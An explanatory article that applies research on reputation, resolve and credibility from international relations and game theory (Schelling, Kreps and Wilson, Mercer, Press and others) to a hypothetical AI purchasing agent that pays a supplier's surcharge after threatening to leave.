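# Whether backing down damages an AI agent's future credibility

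## What it means for an agent to back down

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation with little supervision. It can exchange messages, compare offers, place orders and pay. Some of these tasks involve bargaining, and an agent that bargains will sometimes give way. Giving way once may make it an easier target later. Scholars of international relations have asked since the early Cold War whether this is true of states. The conventional answer, which the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice* calls "Hawkish Reputation Theory", is that backing down does make a state an easier target. Much of the scholarship since the 1990s disputes this.

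In a hypothetical case, a retailer uses a purchasing agent to book its freight, and one of its suppliers adds a surcharge that will cost the retailer $2,000 over the year. The agent says it will move the retailer's orders elsewhere unless the supplier drops the surcharge. The supplier refuses. Moving the orders would cost $5,000 over the same year in higher rates and staff time, so the agent keeps the supplier and pays the surcharge. The agents of the retailer's other suppliers can read the log of the exchange.

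The purchasing agent gave up the $2,000 at stake and failed to carry out its threat. "Backing down" covers both, but an agent can do either one alone. If it had paid without threatening to leave, it would have given up the money but had no threat to carry out. If it had threatened to leave, stayed, and deducted the surcharge from its payments until the supplier stopped asking, it would have kept the money but still failed to carry out its threat.

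The retailer is the agent's principal, the party it acts for. The supplier is the agent's counterparty. The log is part of the agent's record, the stored history of its past conduct that counterparties can consult.

### Resolve, credibility and two kinds of reputation

Resolve is how much loss an actor will accept to get its way on an issue. Writers on international relations define it in terms of war. *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) borrows the political scientist Jonathan Mercer's wording, "the extent to which a state will risk war to achieve its objectives", and adds that resolve depends on how much the state values the stake and how much it minds the losses from fighting. For the retailer, the comparable loss is the cost of moving its orders. Resolve can differ from issue to issue, so a retailer that pays a small surcharge with little complaint may fight hard over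 delivery dates in December. Resolve is also private information, so the supplier has to guess at the retailer's.

Credibility, which is narrower, is how likely others think an actor is to carry out a particular threat or promise. The purchasing agent's threat had little credibility with any supplier that could estimate the $5,000, whatever the agent had done before. If a rival haulier had been offering the same rates, the threat would have been easy to believe even from an agent with no track record.

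A credible threat can still fail. One critic, replying to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in the security web magazine War on the Rocks, pointed out that Saddam Hussein believed the United States would act against him and chose to resist anyway. A supplier might likewise believe the retailer will leave and still keep the surcharge, because dropping it for one customer would mean dropping it for all of them.

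Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, define a reputation as a belief others hold about an actor's trait or behavioural tendency, based on the actor's past behaviour. *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence* makes clear that reputation does not depend on being liked. Observers can disagree, so one actor can have several reputations for the same trait. Dafoe and colleagues advise writers to specify whose reputation they mean, what it is for, and who holds the belief.

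Two kinds of reputation matter for the freight case. A reputation for resolve is what others believe about an actor's resolve because of its past behavior. Dafoe and colleagues limit it to "a certain class of disputes", so the retailer can be known for yielding on surcharges but holding firm on delivery dates. A reputation for honesty is what others believe about whether an actor does what it says it will, whether that is to fight or to yield. Some writers also call this a "reputation for resolve", and the two are easy to confuse because an actor that carries out its threats usually looks both tough and truthful.

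A reputation for honesty has different uses from a reputation for resolve. An actor with a reputation for honesty, a term that comes from the political scientist Anne Sartori, can create a new commitment by announcing it and can make it as specific as it likes. Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2002) treats diplomacy as "cheap talk", meaning statements that carry no direct penalty, between states that meet repeatedly in changing circumstances. A state caught bluffing then communicates less effectively and is less likely to get what it wants in the near future. Most research has nevertheless been about resolve, and *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler, 2020) calls the recent literature myopic for this focus.

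Which of the purchasing agent's reputations the payment affects depends on what the agent said beforehand. The table shows whether each reputation would rise or fall if observers drew any conclusion from the payment.

| What the agent announces | What it does | Reputation for resolve | Reputation for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will move its orders unless the surcharge goes | Pays | Falls | Falls |
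| Nothing | Pays | Falls | Stays the same |
| It objects, but will pay if the supplier insists | Pays | Falls | Rises |
| It will move its orders unless the surcharge goes | Moves | Rises | Rises |
| It will pay | Moves | Rises | Falls |

The retailer loses the same $2,000 every time the agent pays. But if the agent objected honestly, other suppliers have learned that it means what it writes, which may help the retailer the next time the agent writes that it will leave.

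Moving the orders would be a display of toughness if the agent did it to influence later opponents, because resisting would cost more than the stake. The retailer would spend $5,000 to avoid paying $2,000. To recover the other $3,000, it would have to discourage other suppliers from trying surcharges of their own.

### Four steps from a concession to damage

A reputation is a belief that observers hold, so an act can damage it only indirectly. An observer has to see the act, draw a lasting conclusion about the actor, apply that conclusion to a later dispute, and act on it.

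In Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's account, Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 went through all four. Argentina had wanted the islands, a British colony, for decades. Its foreign minister, Costa Mendez, had watched Britain's conduct in earlier colonial disputes, from Suez in 1956 to Rhodesia, and concluded that Britain made deals over such places and did not fight for them. He expected the same in the Falklands, and the junta invaded. Britain sent a task force. Argentina's belief about British resolve was wrong, at least for these islands, but Britain still had to fight a war because of it.

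The first step, seeing the act, depends partly on how public the act is. Dafoe and colleagues, citing Barry O'Neill's work on honour, report that a humiliation seen by several people generally does much less harm when each is unsure whether anyone else saw it than when everybody knows that everybody did. A log open to every supplier is close to the worst case for the retailer, because each supplier's agent can read about the payment and assume that the others have read about it too.

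The payment is hard to interpret because it supports several conclusions. The retailer may be soft on surcharges, or no other haulier may have had trucks free that month, in which case observers learn something about the freight market and very little about the retailer. Prior expectations also matter a great deal. Dafoe and colleagues use the example of the Senkaku/Diaoyu islands, which Japan and China both claim. The United States loses little reputation by failing to defend the islands if nobody thinks its security commitment to Japan covers them, but a good deal if other governments think it does.

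By that logic, a supplier that knows about the $5,000 learns almost nothing about resolve from the payment, since nearly any buyer would have paid. It learns more from the broken threat, which the agent didn't need to make. Even for states, it is unclear how long such a conclusion lasts. Dafoe and colleagues' list of unsettled questions includes how fast reputations decay and whether one deviant act can destroy a reputation or only wear it down.

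Then the observer has to apply the conclusion to a different dispute. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reason that a state that backs down probably cares little about the issue relative to what it would lose by fighting, and so would probably concede in similar disputes. Theorists generally agree that past behaviour is a better guide the closer the two contexts are in place, time, subject and stakes, but not on how quickly it becomes less useful as the contexts differ more. A dispute over a fuel surcharge resembles one over a handling surcharge, but it is less clear whether it resembles one over damaged goods.

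When a country backs down, the observer also has to decide whether it has learned about the leader, the party, the government or the nation. Dafoe and colleagues conjecture that a reputation attaches to whoever has the most influence over the behaviour, which would explain why the evidence that individual leaders have their own reputations is strongest in autocracies.

Last, somebody has to act on the bad reputation. A supplier that privately thinks the retailer is weak but changes nothing does it no harm. In Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's analysis, a bad reputation leads those who would have made a demand anyway to ask for more, and it encourages demands from those who would otherwise have made none. The second effect is a failure of general deterrence, which means discouraging challenges before any crisis begins. This failure is easy to miss, because a supplier that adds a new surcharge in March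 has no reason to mention that it read the log in January.

Any of the four steps can fail on its own. If each had a 70% chance of holding, given that the previous ones held, all four would hold about a quarter of the time.

### How a software agent differs from a state

Research that Dafoe and colleagues review suggests that a country can reset the credibility of its threats and promises by removing the leader who broke them. That is a drastic step for a country, but a retailer can make a similar change to its purchasing agent in an afternoon.

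The retailer can reconfigure the agent, for instance by instructing it never to pay a surcharge before getting a second quote, or install an updated model. After either change, the agent might not repeat the conduct in its old record, and a supplier may have no way to tell. The retailer can also rename the agent. The record then stays with the old name unless a registry or something like it provides a persistent identity, which is an identifier that stays with an agent across interactions so that a record can attach to it.

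Using copies of the same agent works against the retailer. If fifty copies with the same model and instructions negotiate with fifty suppliers, a concession by one is good evidence of what the other forty-nine will do. Nothing in international politics is quite like this. There is only one Britain, so an observer who wants to predict what it will do has to rely on past cases that differ from the present one in many ways.

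The agent also acts for a principal, so it may be unclear whether a supplier has learned about the retailer or about the agent's underlying model. Suppose the retailer set a rule that the agent should accept any surcharge under $3,000. The retailer then made the decision, and if the conjecture about influence carries over from governments, the reputation should attach to the retailer and survive any change of software. But suppose the retailer left the decision to the agent, which paid because its model tends to be accommodating. A supplier could then reasonably expect the same from every other company that uses the model, and those companies would be worse off because of a concession they had no part in.

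Finally, the record can be far more complete than diplomatic records. Software can store the exact wording of the threat, the time of the refusal, the amount of the payment, and possibly the agent's instructions. A supplier that could read the $3,000 rule would not need to infer resolve from conduct. A full log can also protect the retailer, since it may include the reason for paying, such as a lack of alternative hauliers.

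Together, these differences probably make the first of the four steps easier for software than for states, because agents can read large numbers of logs with little effort. They make the third harder to judge, because the agent in the next dispute may be an exact copy of the one that backed down or may share only its name.

### Three positions on the damage

The American strategist Thomas Schelling argued during the Cold War that concessions invite challenges, because observers who have seen an actor back down expect it to do so again and press it harder. Mercer and his fellow political scientist Daryl Press argue that opponents judge each dispute afresh. Mercer's reason is that they attribute a retreat to the circumstances, while Press's is that they look at present power and interests instead of past conduct. On another view, which owes much to Sartori, agents can be credible without displays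 of toughness if counterparties have good reason to believe what they say, including when they say they will yield.

Schelling's argument needs all four steps to hold. Mercer rejects the second, in which observers draw a lasting conclusion about the actor, and Press rejects the third, in which they apply that conclusion to a new dispute. Sartori keeps all four steps but changes the conclusion to one about whether the actor means its threats. On that view, the purchasing agent would damage its credibility mainly by making a threat it did not mean, and the $2,000 would matter much less.

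## The case that one concession invites the next challenge

In the 1950s the United States had to decide whether to fight for Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists had kept when they lost the mainland. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling suspected that the American government had no real desire to take risks for the island, but felt unable to leave under pressure because of what its opponents would then expect of it elsewhere. He wrote that American threats were interdependent, because if the Americans did not react in one place, Soviet leaders would not believe them when they said they would react in another.

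Schelling imagined the Americans letting the Soviets take California, then attacking in full force when the Soviets reached for Texas. He joked that the Soviets could sue for breach of promise, because the Americans had virtually told them they could have Texas too. In this story the Soviets misunderstand which places the Americans would fight for, without necessarily thinking them weak, and Schelling blamed the Americans for communicating badly. A retailer that pays a fuel surcharge without comment runs a similar risk, since the haulier may sincerely believe that fuel surcharges are now part of the deal.

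Schelling put limits on the argument. He wrote elsewhere in the book that keeping up others' expectations could be worth some sacrifice and risk, but not on every occasion. He also thought a government could not link its commitments at will. He doubted that the United States could identify itself with Pakistan as it did with Great Britain, however many treaties it signed, because the link depended on what Soviet and Chinese leaders expected, and neither side fully controlled those expectations. Some threats are credible without a reputation behind them. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had needed to calculate whether that was the right policy.

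*Selling Schelling Short* (2015) argues that critics such as Mercer and Press turned a claim about two superpowers into a general law. It relies on an earlier essay about bargaining, in which Schelling wrote that a union with many negotiations ahead can refuse a concession more convincingly than a management that deals with no other union, because the union can point to everything it would lose elsewhere. Schelling also described "continuous negotiations", in which the same two parties will meet again over other matters, and each can say that giving way now would change what the other expects later. On this reading, reputation matters most between repeat opponents. This fits the bargaining essay better than the 1966 chapter, where Schelling explained American support for India against China partly by a wish to preserve confidence in American deterrence "all the way around the world to Europe".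 He therefore did expect distant observers to draw conclusions.

Schelling described what opponents would conclude from a concession, but did not show that a well-informed opponent should draw that conclusion. The first simple model of the problem implied that such an opponent should not.

### Selten's chain store

Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, imagined a chain with a branch in each of twenty towns. Each town has one local competitor who may open a shop, and the competitors decide in turn, knowing what happened before. The chain earns 5 in a town where the competitor stays out, 2 where it shares the market and 0 where it starts a price war. It would earn 40 by sharing all twenty towns and 100 if every competitor stayed out. The obvious plan is to start a price war with the first few competitors to frighten off the rest.

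The freight case shows why the plan fails. Suppose the retailer buys from twenty hauliers, who can each demand a $2,000 surcharge in turn and who all read the log. A rival firm has cut its rates since the earlier example, so moving one haulier's orders now costs $3,000 instead of $5,000. The agent would still rather pay the surcharge than move the orders. Everyone knows these figures and knows that the others know them.

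No haulier comes after the twentieth, so the agent gains nothing by resisting it and pays $2,000 to avoid losing $3,000. The twentieth haulier can work this out, and makes its demand. Resisting the nineteenth would be worthwhile only if that deterred the twentieth, but the twentieth will make its demand whatever happens, so the agent pays the nineteenth too. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth, and so on back to the first. All twenty make their demands, and the agent pays $40,000.

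Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that a record of toughness would change nothing. If the agent had resisted nineteen times, the twentieth haulier would still expect it to pay. A concession does no damage either, because every haulier already expected one. Selten did not think people would behave like this. He called the result a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning" and thought a theory of limited rationality was needed to explain what people do.

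The induction starts from the last haulier, so it cannot begin if the supply of hauliers is endless. Milgrom and Roberts show that a credible threat to resist every haulier is then easy to construct. However, many other outcomes are equally consistent with rational play, so an endless series means that reputation can matter, not that it will.

The induction also needs an unusual amount of shared knowledge. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) credits Paul Milgrom with observing that it can fail even when every challenger knows the defender would rather yield, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. The defender may then resist to impress the others, and each challenger has to allow for that. A log would remove this doubt if it showed the agent's true costs to every supplier and each supplier knew the others could see them too. By this logic, a retailer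 that wants to look tough has a reason to keep its agent's instructions private.

### A small doubt about the defender

Kreps and Wilson kept Selten's fixed number of challengers and his rational players. But in their model, the challengers think there is a small probability, p, that the defender is a commitment type, a player who never gives way, whatever the consequences. (In their version this type enjoys fighting, so it always fights in the solution they favour.) Otherwise the defender is ordinary and would rather yield than fight in any single dispute. The defender knows which type it is. Its reputation for resolve is p, which each challenger revises after seeing how the defender treated the earlier ones.

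| What happens | The challenger gets | An ordinary defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| No demand | 0 | a, which is more than 1 |
| A demand, and the defender yields | b, which is between 0 and 1 | 0 |
| A demand, and the defender resists | b − 1 | −1 |

A challenger that expects resistance with probability r gains b − r on average from a demand, so it makes one when r is below b. In the freight case, resisting costs the retailer $1,000 more than paying, and the retailer saves $2,000 if a haulier makes no demand, so a is 2 in thousands of dollars.

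The solution again starts with the last challenger, which knows that an ordinary defender will yield. The challenger therefore expects resistance with probability p, and does not challenge if p is above b.

With two challengers left, an ordinary defender can gain by resisting. If p is already above b, resisting preserves that reputation and deters the last challenger. The defender loses 1 but gains a, which is greater than 1, so it is certain to resist.

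If p is below b, an ordinary defender has to mix, which means resisting with some probability between zero and one. If it always resisted, resistance would carry no information, so the last challenger would keep its old belief and make its demand, and the defender would lose 1 for nothing. If it always yielded, only a commitment type would ever resist, so an ordinary defender could scare off the last challenger by resisting once. The right probability leaves the last challenger, after it has seen resistance, believing that the chance of a commitment type is exactly b, which makes it indifferent between making its demand and staying quiet.

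Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the defender's reputation after resistance as p divided by the total probability of resistance from either type. For that to equal b, the total probability of resistance must be p/b. The challenger with two left stays quiet if p/b is above b, which means p is above b². With three left, the same steps give b³. With n left, the challenger stays quiet if p is above bⁿ, makes a demand if p is below it, and may do either if the two are equal.

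Since b is less than 1, bⁿ shrinks quickly as n grows. In Kreps and Wilson's example, b is one half and the defender has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the fighting kind. That chance is enough to deter the next challenger if more than ten remain.

A commitment type never yields, so once a defender yields, challengers know it is ordinary, and p, the probability they assign to its being a commitment type, falls to zero. The players are then in Selten's game, in which every later challenger makes a demand and the defender concedes each time. Kreps and Wilson also assume that challengers who have seen one concession disregard any later resistance, so the defender cannot rebuild its reputation.

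Part of this was their choice. In the solution, neither type of defender yields early in the series, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to believe about one that does, and they had to supply a belief. They chose zero, which is a larger drop than they needed. In their worked example, p is one in ten and b is one half. There, any drop below one in sixteen would keep an ordinary defender from yielding early, because one extra challenger would then come forward near the end, and the defender would lose more from that than from resisting once.

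Kreps and Wilson also had to rule out observers who read resistance as weakness. Without that assumption, the model has some odd solutions. In one, with two challengers and p equal to two thirds, even a defender who enjoys fighting yields to the first challenger, because the second would take a fight as evidence of an ordinary defender and make a demand. They reasonably call this solution not very sensible, but they assumed, rather than derived, that observers would take resistance as a sign of toughness.

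### Twenty hauliers

Let b be 0.5 in the freight case, so that a haulier gains as much from the surcharge as it would lose if the retailer left, and let the agent's reputation p be 0.05. This is above the threshold when five hauliers are left (0.5⁵, or about 0.031) but below it when four are left (0.5⁴, or 0.0625). The first sixteen hauliers therefore make no demand.

If one of the first fifteen challengers did ask, even an ordinary agent would always resist. Resisting the first would cost it $1,000 but deter the next fifteen, which is worth $30,000. It would resist the sixteenth about 79% of the time, which is still often enough that the challenger would expect to lose by asking.

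The seventeenth haulier does make a demand. An ordinary agent resists it with probability 0.37. Allowing for the 5% chance that the agent is a commitment type, the overall chance of resistance is 40%, and a haulier gains on average from asking whenever that chance is below 50%. If the agent pays, its reputation falls to zero and the last three hauliers all ask and collect. If it resists, its reputation rises from 0.05 to 0.125. The table shows an agent that faces a demand from each of the last four hauliers and has resisted all the previous ones.

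| Hauliers left | Reputation at which the haulier is indifferent | The agent's reputation | Chance that an ordinary agent resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

An ordinary agent is willing to choose at random between resisting and conceding because its expected net gain is zero either way. Resisting costs $1,000, but the next haulier then stays quiet with probability 1/a, here one half. A quiet haulier is worth $2,000, so the expected benefit of resisting is also $1,000.

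Over the whole series, an ordinary agent expects to end up $32,000 better off than if it had paid everyone. All of that comes from the sixteen hauliers that never ask, because the prospect of resistance alone deters them. The agent's reputation stays at 0.05 throughout that stretch because nothing happens to change it. This makes the model hard to check against real disputes, including the statistical work on states, because early concessions never occur in it. If a real agent backs down early, either somebody has made a mistake or the model leaves something out.

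The result also depends on where the 5% comes from. Kreps and Wilson took the initial doubt as given, and they suspected that an analyst could get almost any result by choosing the right small doubt. They added that game theory would not help with the choice. For purchasing agents, the doubt is at least easy to picture, since some companies may instruct their software never to pay a surcharge. In the theory, p stays at zero after a concession, but a change of model can revive the doubt.

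### Impatience, varied costs and stubborn challengers

The original freight figures do not fit the model as it stands. When moving the orders costs $5,000, resisting costs $3,000 more than paying, while a haulier that never asks saves the defender only $2,000. The ratio of that saving to the extra cost, *a*, is two thirds, so the saving from one quiet haulier no longer covers the cost of resisting once. Kreps and Wilson report that a ratio below 1 complicates the last part of the series but does not change the early part. If enough challengers remain, an ordinary defender is still certain to resist, and the challengers still keep quiet.

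Impatience weakens deterrence more. Let ρ be the weight the defender gives the next dispute relative to the present one. If ρ is below 1/(a + 1), which is one third when a is 2, an ordinary defender yields to the first challenge. A reputation then deters challengers only if it is above b, however many of them are waiting.

Kreps and Wilson's basic result is the same whether twenty challengers ask once each or one challenger asks twenty times, though facing several at once is a different case. The result changes if the returning challenger has a reputation of its own. Suppose the retailer's agent deals with a single haulier, which may itself be stubborn and keep demanding surcharges whatever happens. Both sides then have a reason to pretend to be stubborn. The haulier keeps asking, the agent keeps resisting, and each loses money while it waits for the other to give in. Kreps and Wilson compare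 this to a game of chicken.

They solve a version with continuous play, and its formulas can be applied to the freight numbers. With a at 2, b at 0.5 and a 5% chance that the agent is a commitment type, an ordinary agent gains nothing from its reputation once the chance of a stubborn haulier reaches the square root of 0.05, about 22%. Below that level it still gains, but a 10% chance of a stubborn haulier removes about 45% of the gain. A challenger that will meet the defender only once has little reason to feign stubbornness, so this is chiefly a problem between regular trading partners.

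Milgrom and Roberts, who began their work independently, built a more varied model. Every ordinary defender loses something by resisting, but some lose more than others, and only the defender knows how much it would lose. Challengers also vary, and a few have so little to lose that they will make a demand even when certain of resistance. Challengers initially allow a small chance that the defender follows a rule of always resisting, and another small chance that it follows a rule of always yielding.

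This model has a single solution, and no player has to randomize. A defender resists if its cost is below a cutoff, which is higher when more challengers remain. Reckless challengers come forward early and the defender resists them, which is more realistic than the quiet opening stretch in Kreps and Wilson's model. A defender that fails to resist even once still loses its reputation for good, and every later challenger makes a demand.

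For a long series the cutoff has a simple form. Write q for the probability that a challenger will ask even if it is sure of resistance. Then the defender resists as long as the cost of resisting, measured in multiples of what it saves when nobody asks, is below

ρ(1 − q) / (1 − ρ(1 − q)).

With ρ at 0.9 and q at 0.1, the limit is about 4.3. In the original freight figures, the cost is $3,000, or 1.5 times the $2,000 saving. That is below the limit, so the agent should resist. With ρ at 0.6, the limit drops to about 1.2, and the agent should pay. How much a retailer cares about its next dispute can therefore determine whether the agent should resist, even when the surcharge and the switching cost stay the same.

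Milgrom and Roberts thought they saw this logic in shipping, among other industries. Early twentieth-century government studies had found many cases of shipping lines using "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers. Milgrom and Roberts conceded that it was hard to tell whether any of the lines had done so to deter later entrants.

All these solutions require the analyst to work out exactly what everyone does. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989), Drew Fudenberg and David Levine instead asked how badly a defender could do in any outcome that rational play allows, when it faces an endless series of challengers who each appear once. Their answer relies on an ordinary defender always being able to copy the commitment type and resist everyone. A challenger makes a demand only if it thinks the chance of resistance is b or less. Each time the defender resists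 a demand, its reputation therefore grows by a factor of at least 1/b, so if b is 0.5, its reputation at least doubles.

Starting from 0.05, four doublings take the reputation to 0.8, well above the level at which any haulier would make a demand. So the imitator meets at most four demands, however long the series runs, and at worst all four come at the start. If the retailer gives each dispute 1% less weight than the one before, its discounted average gain over paying everyone is at least $1,880 per haulier, out of a possible $2,000. If it gives each dispute 10% less weight, the guarantee falls to about $970. This guarantee is probably the most robust theoretical support for defending a reputation, since it does not depend on anyone finding the right solution. It still requires hauliers to believe from the start that a commitment type is possible, and to see accurately what the agent does.

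### Concessions by accident

In Kreps and Wilson's model, a single concession ends a player's reputation for toughness because a commitment type never concedes, so conceding reveals that the player is not one. Kreps and Wilson acknowledged that they had made reputation easy to destroy, and that its power "seems to be positively related to its fragility".

Suppose an agent instructed never to pay still pays in 5% of disputes, because of a software fault or because its language model misapplies the instructions. With four hauliers left, an ordinary agent pays about 63% of the time. A haulier that sees a payment at that stage should lower its estimate of p, the probability that the agent has those instructions, from 0.05 to about 0.004, which is barely above zero.

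Early in the series, the same payment would mean very little. Hauliers expect an ordinary agent to copy the commitment type at that stage, and to pay by accident just as often. A payment is then equally likely from either type, so p stays at 0.05. This calculation assumes that the agent's conduct stays fixed, but it would change. If an early payment doesn't harm its reputation, an ordinary agent will be tempted to pay now and then and let the hauliers attribute it to a fault.

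*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) models a long-lived player whose actions observers see only through noisy signals, so no single signal can prove a concession. Under these conditions, a player that isn't truly committed cannot keep up a false reputation forever. While observers trust it, one bad signal barely changes their opinion, so it slips a little more often than a committed player would. No single concession destroys its reputation, but over a long enough series of signals, observers detect the difference and become almost certain that it isn't committed. Play then settles into what it would have been if they had known this from the start.

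Fudenberg and Levine showed in 1992 that a patient player still has a version of the payoff guarantee when observation is noisy. This is compatible with Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson's theorem, because the guarantee counts gains from the start of the series and the theorem concerns its distant end. The theorem also leaves open how long a reputation takes to wear away, and it requires a steady supply of evidence, which hauliers don't provide if they never make a demand. An agent whose reputation deters every haulier from making demands could therefore keep that reputation much longer.

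Adolph and Wolfstetter's *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1996) models a different error. A tough defender is one that can bind itself, before the first dispute, to a complete plan of when to resist and when to yield. Challengers see every action correctly but have a small chance of misreading the plan. As in Selten's result, every challenger makes a demand and no defender ever resists.

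To see why, suppose a tough defender plans to resist some challengers, and consider the last of these. An ordinary defender will have copied the plan in every earlier dispute, so the challengers have learned nothing and p is still at its starting value, which Adolph and Wolfstetter assume is below b. An ordinary defender has no reason to resist this challenger, because all the later ones will make demands anyway. The challenger therefore makes its demand. The tough defender must then fight, which harms it and deters nobody, so it would have done better to leave that fight out of its plan. But then some earlier fight becomes the last one, and the same objection applies to it.

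Publishing the plan does not help, because challengers can work out which plan a sensible tough defender would pick. If the announced plan is different, they attribute the difference to an error in transmission, even if such errors are very rare.

The result has two restrictions. Adolph and Wolfstetter do not let the defender commit itself to a plan that involves chance, and they accept that allowing this might bring back outcomes in which commitment is worth something. The result also depends on the tough defender choosing its plan. If it is bound to resist everyone, the game is the same as Kreps and Wilson's and reputation works as before. For a retailer, this is the difference between writing "never pay" into the agent's instructions because that looks profitable and using an agent whose developer happened to train it to be stubborn. If hauliers might misread the instructions, only the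 stubborn agent gives them a reason to keep quiet in this model.

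## The case that opponents judge the present dispute, not the record

In the economists' models, every challenger revises its opinion of the defender after each dispute. Starting in the 1990s, several political scientists searched the historical record for governments doing the same and found little evidence of it. The best known are Ted Hopf, Jonathan Mercer, Daryl Press and Shiping Tang. They agree that backing down does little or no harm to a state's credibility with opponents, but they give different reasons, some of which conflict.

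### Mercer on character and circumstances

An observer can explain a government's retreat by its character (it is timid) or by its circumstances (its army was not ready). Only the explanation from character is much help in predicting what the government will do in the next dispute, when the circumstances will have changed. Mercer (1996), in *Reputation and International Politics*, argues that observers choose between the two partly according to what they wanted to happen, attributing conduct they dislike to character and conduct they welcome to circumstances. In a later summary, NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, stresses the role in his argument of the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to overrate character when explaining what other people do.

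An adversary usually welcomes a retreat and an ally usually resents one, so there are four combinations.

| Observer | The actor stands firm | The actor yields |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Dislikes it and credits character, so a reputation for resolve can form | Welcomes it and credits circumstances, so no reputation for weakness forms |
| Ally | Welcomes it and credits circumstances, so no reputation for resolve forms | Dislikes it and blames character, so a reputation for weakness can form |

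In the freight case, the supplier that collected the surcharge got what it wanted. On Mercer's theory, its staff would decide that the retailer had paid because it couldn't find another haulier that month, and would expect it to refuse next time. But if several buyers had agreed to refuse surcharges together, the payment would annoy the others, and they might well call the retailer spineless. The retailer would then lose the other buyers' confidence by backing down, even though it hadn't encouraged new surcharges.

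The labels "ally" and "adversary" are only a rough guide to what an observer wanted. When North Korea attacked South Korea in 1950, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson was certain that his country's credibility was at stake. The American Conservative's *The Cult of “Credibility”* reproduces a passage by Mercer saying that French leaders instead feared American resolve would start a major war over unimportant territory. By Mercer's rule, an ally that dislikes American firmness should attribute it to American character.

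Mercer's main evidence comes from three crises before the First World War. Germany challenged France over Morocco in 1905–06 and again in 1911, in the Agadir crisis. Between the two, Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia-Herzegovina, and Russia supported Serbia's protests but then gave way. The same few governments took part throughout, so each could judge the others by their recent conduct. Harvey and Mitton (2016), in *Fighting for Credibility*, quote the rival proposition that Mercer drew from deterrence theory, that a state looks irresolute if it yields and resolute if it stands firm, and that others base their expectations for the next crisis on its conduct in the last.

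If the deterrence proposition is right, Germany and Austria-Hungary should have thought Russia irresolute after it backed down in the Bosnian crisis. Mercer's theory instead predicts that they would attribute the retreat to circumstances, while Serbia would blame Russia's character. In a summary of this research that Appel (2013) quotes in *America’s Reputation Isn’t On The Line*, Mercer says that leaders did worry about their reputations but were often mistaken. Dafoe and colleagues report that his book concludes that people do not consistently use past behaviour to predict similar behaviour.

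Russia's case is weak evidence that observers' wishes drive their explanations. Russia had lost a war to Japan in 1905 and was in poor shape to fight another, so an observer with no wishes either way would also have blamed circumstances. Mercer also claims that people fit new evidence to their existing beliefs, but Dafoe and colleagues point out that someone who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule also interprets new evidence in light of what they already believe. Retreats that an adversary welcomed and that had no good excuse would better test whether wishes drive the explanation.

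*Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation* examines how militant Islamists perceived American and Soviet interventions in the Muslim world since the 1980s. It challenges Mercer's claim that an act observers welcome earns no reputation for irresolution, and argues that the militants' biases undercut any reputation for resolve when a superpower stood firm. This reverses both of Mercer's predictions about adversaries but leads to the same advice, since there is no point in fighting to impress people who will discount the fighting.

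### Press on power and interests

According to Press's theory, current calculus, leaders who face a threat ask whether the opponent has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. They ignore the opponent's history because the present facts are better evidence, not because they are biased. A supplier that thinks this way disbelieves the purchasing agent's threat to move its orders because moving them would cost too much, whatever is in the log.

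Press compared this with what he called "past actions" theory, in which leaders judge an opponent's credibility by its history of keeping or breaking commitments. He searched government documents for the reasons leaders gave when they estimated what an opponent would do, and checked whether their estimates followed the opponent's record or the balance of power and interests.

In *The Credibility of Power* (2004), Press studied German decision-making in the crises over Austria, Czechoslovakia and Poland. He argues that German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. They did not rely on the Allies' history of keeping or breaking commitments.

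Britain and France were giving way while the balance of power was moving against them, so both theories predict that their threats would lose credibility. The case for current calculus therefore depends on the reasons German leaders gave.

The Cold War evidence distinguishes better between the theories. In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept new terms for Berlin. He let the deadline pass, and did much the same with another in 1961. If American and British officials had judged Soviet threats by past Soviet behaviour, each deadline he let pass should have made the next threat less believable. Press's doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?* (2001), which covers the crises over Berlin and Cuba from 1958 to 1962, finds that Soviet credibility grew instead, as current calculus predicts. The officials worried constantly about their own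 governments' reputation, but did not use the Soviet record to assess Soviet threats.

This is strong evidence that the record did not dominate officials' judgments, but weaker evidence that it had no effect, because the growth of Soviet nuclear strength over the same years could have masked one. Suppose officials gave a Soviet threat a 40% chance of being genuine in 1958 and a 60% chance in 1962. They might have said 70% if Khrushchev had kept his word in between, but the archives can't show what they would have thought in that case.

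Press also limits his claim, writing on the website of Dartmouth, where he teaches, that power and interests drive a country's credibility "at least during crises". Whether the same holds before a crisis begins became a central issue in the debate.

### Hopf, Tang and the disagreements among the sceptics

In 1994, Hopf studied how Soviet policy elites responded to American conduct in a series of crises. According to *Revisiting Reputation*, he found that Soviet leaders inferred nothing about likely American behaviour in Europe or East Asia from what the United States did in peripheral regions. This counts directly against Schelling's worry about confidence in American deterrence on the far side of the world. It doesn't rule out a narrower inference, that a government that gives way in one peripheral region will give way in another. For the retailer, the equivalent would be that a record of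 giving way on surcharges invites more surcharges but has no effect on disputes over December deliveries.

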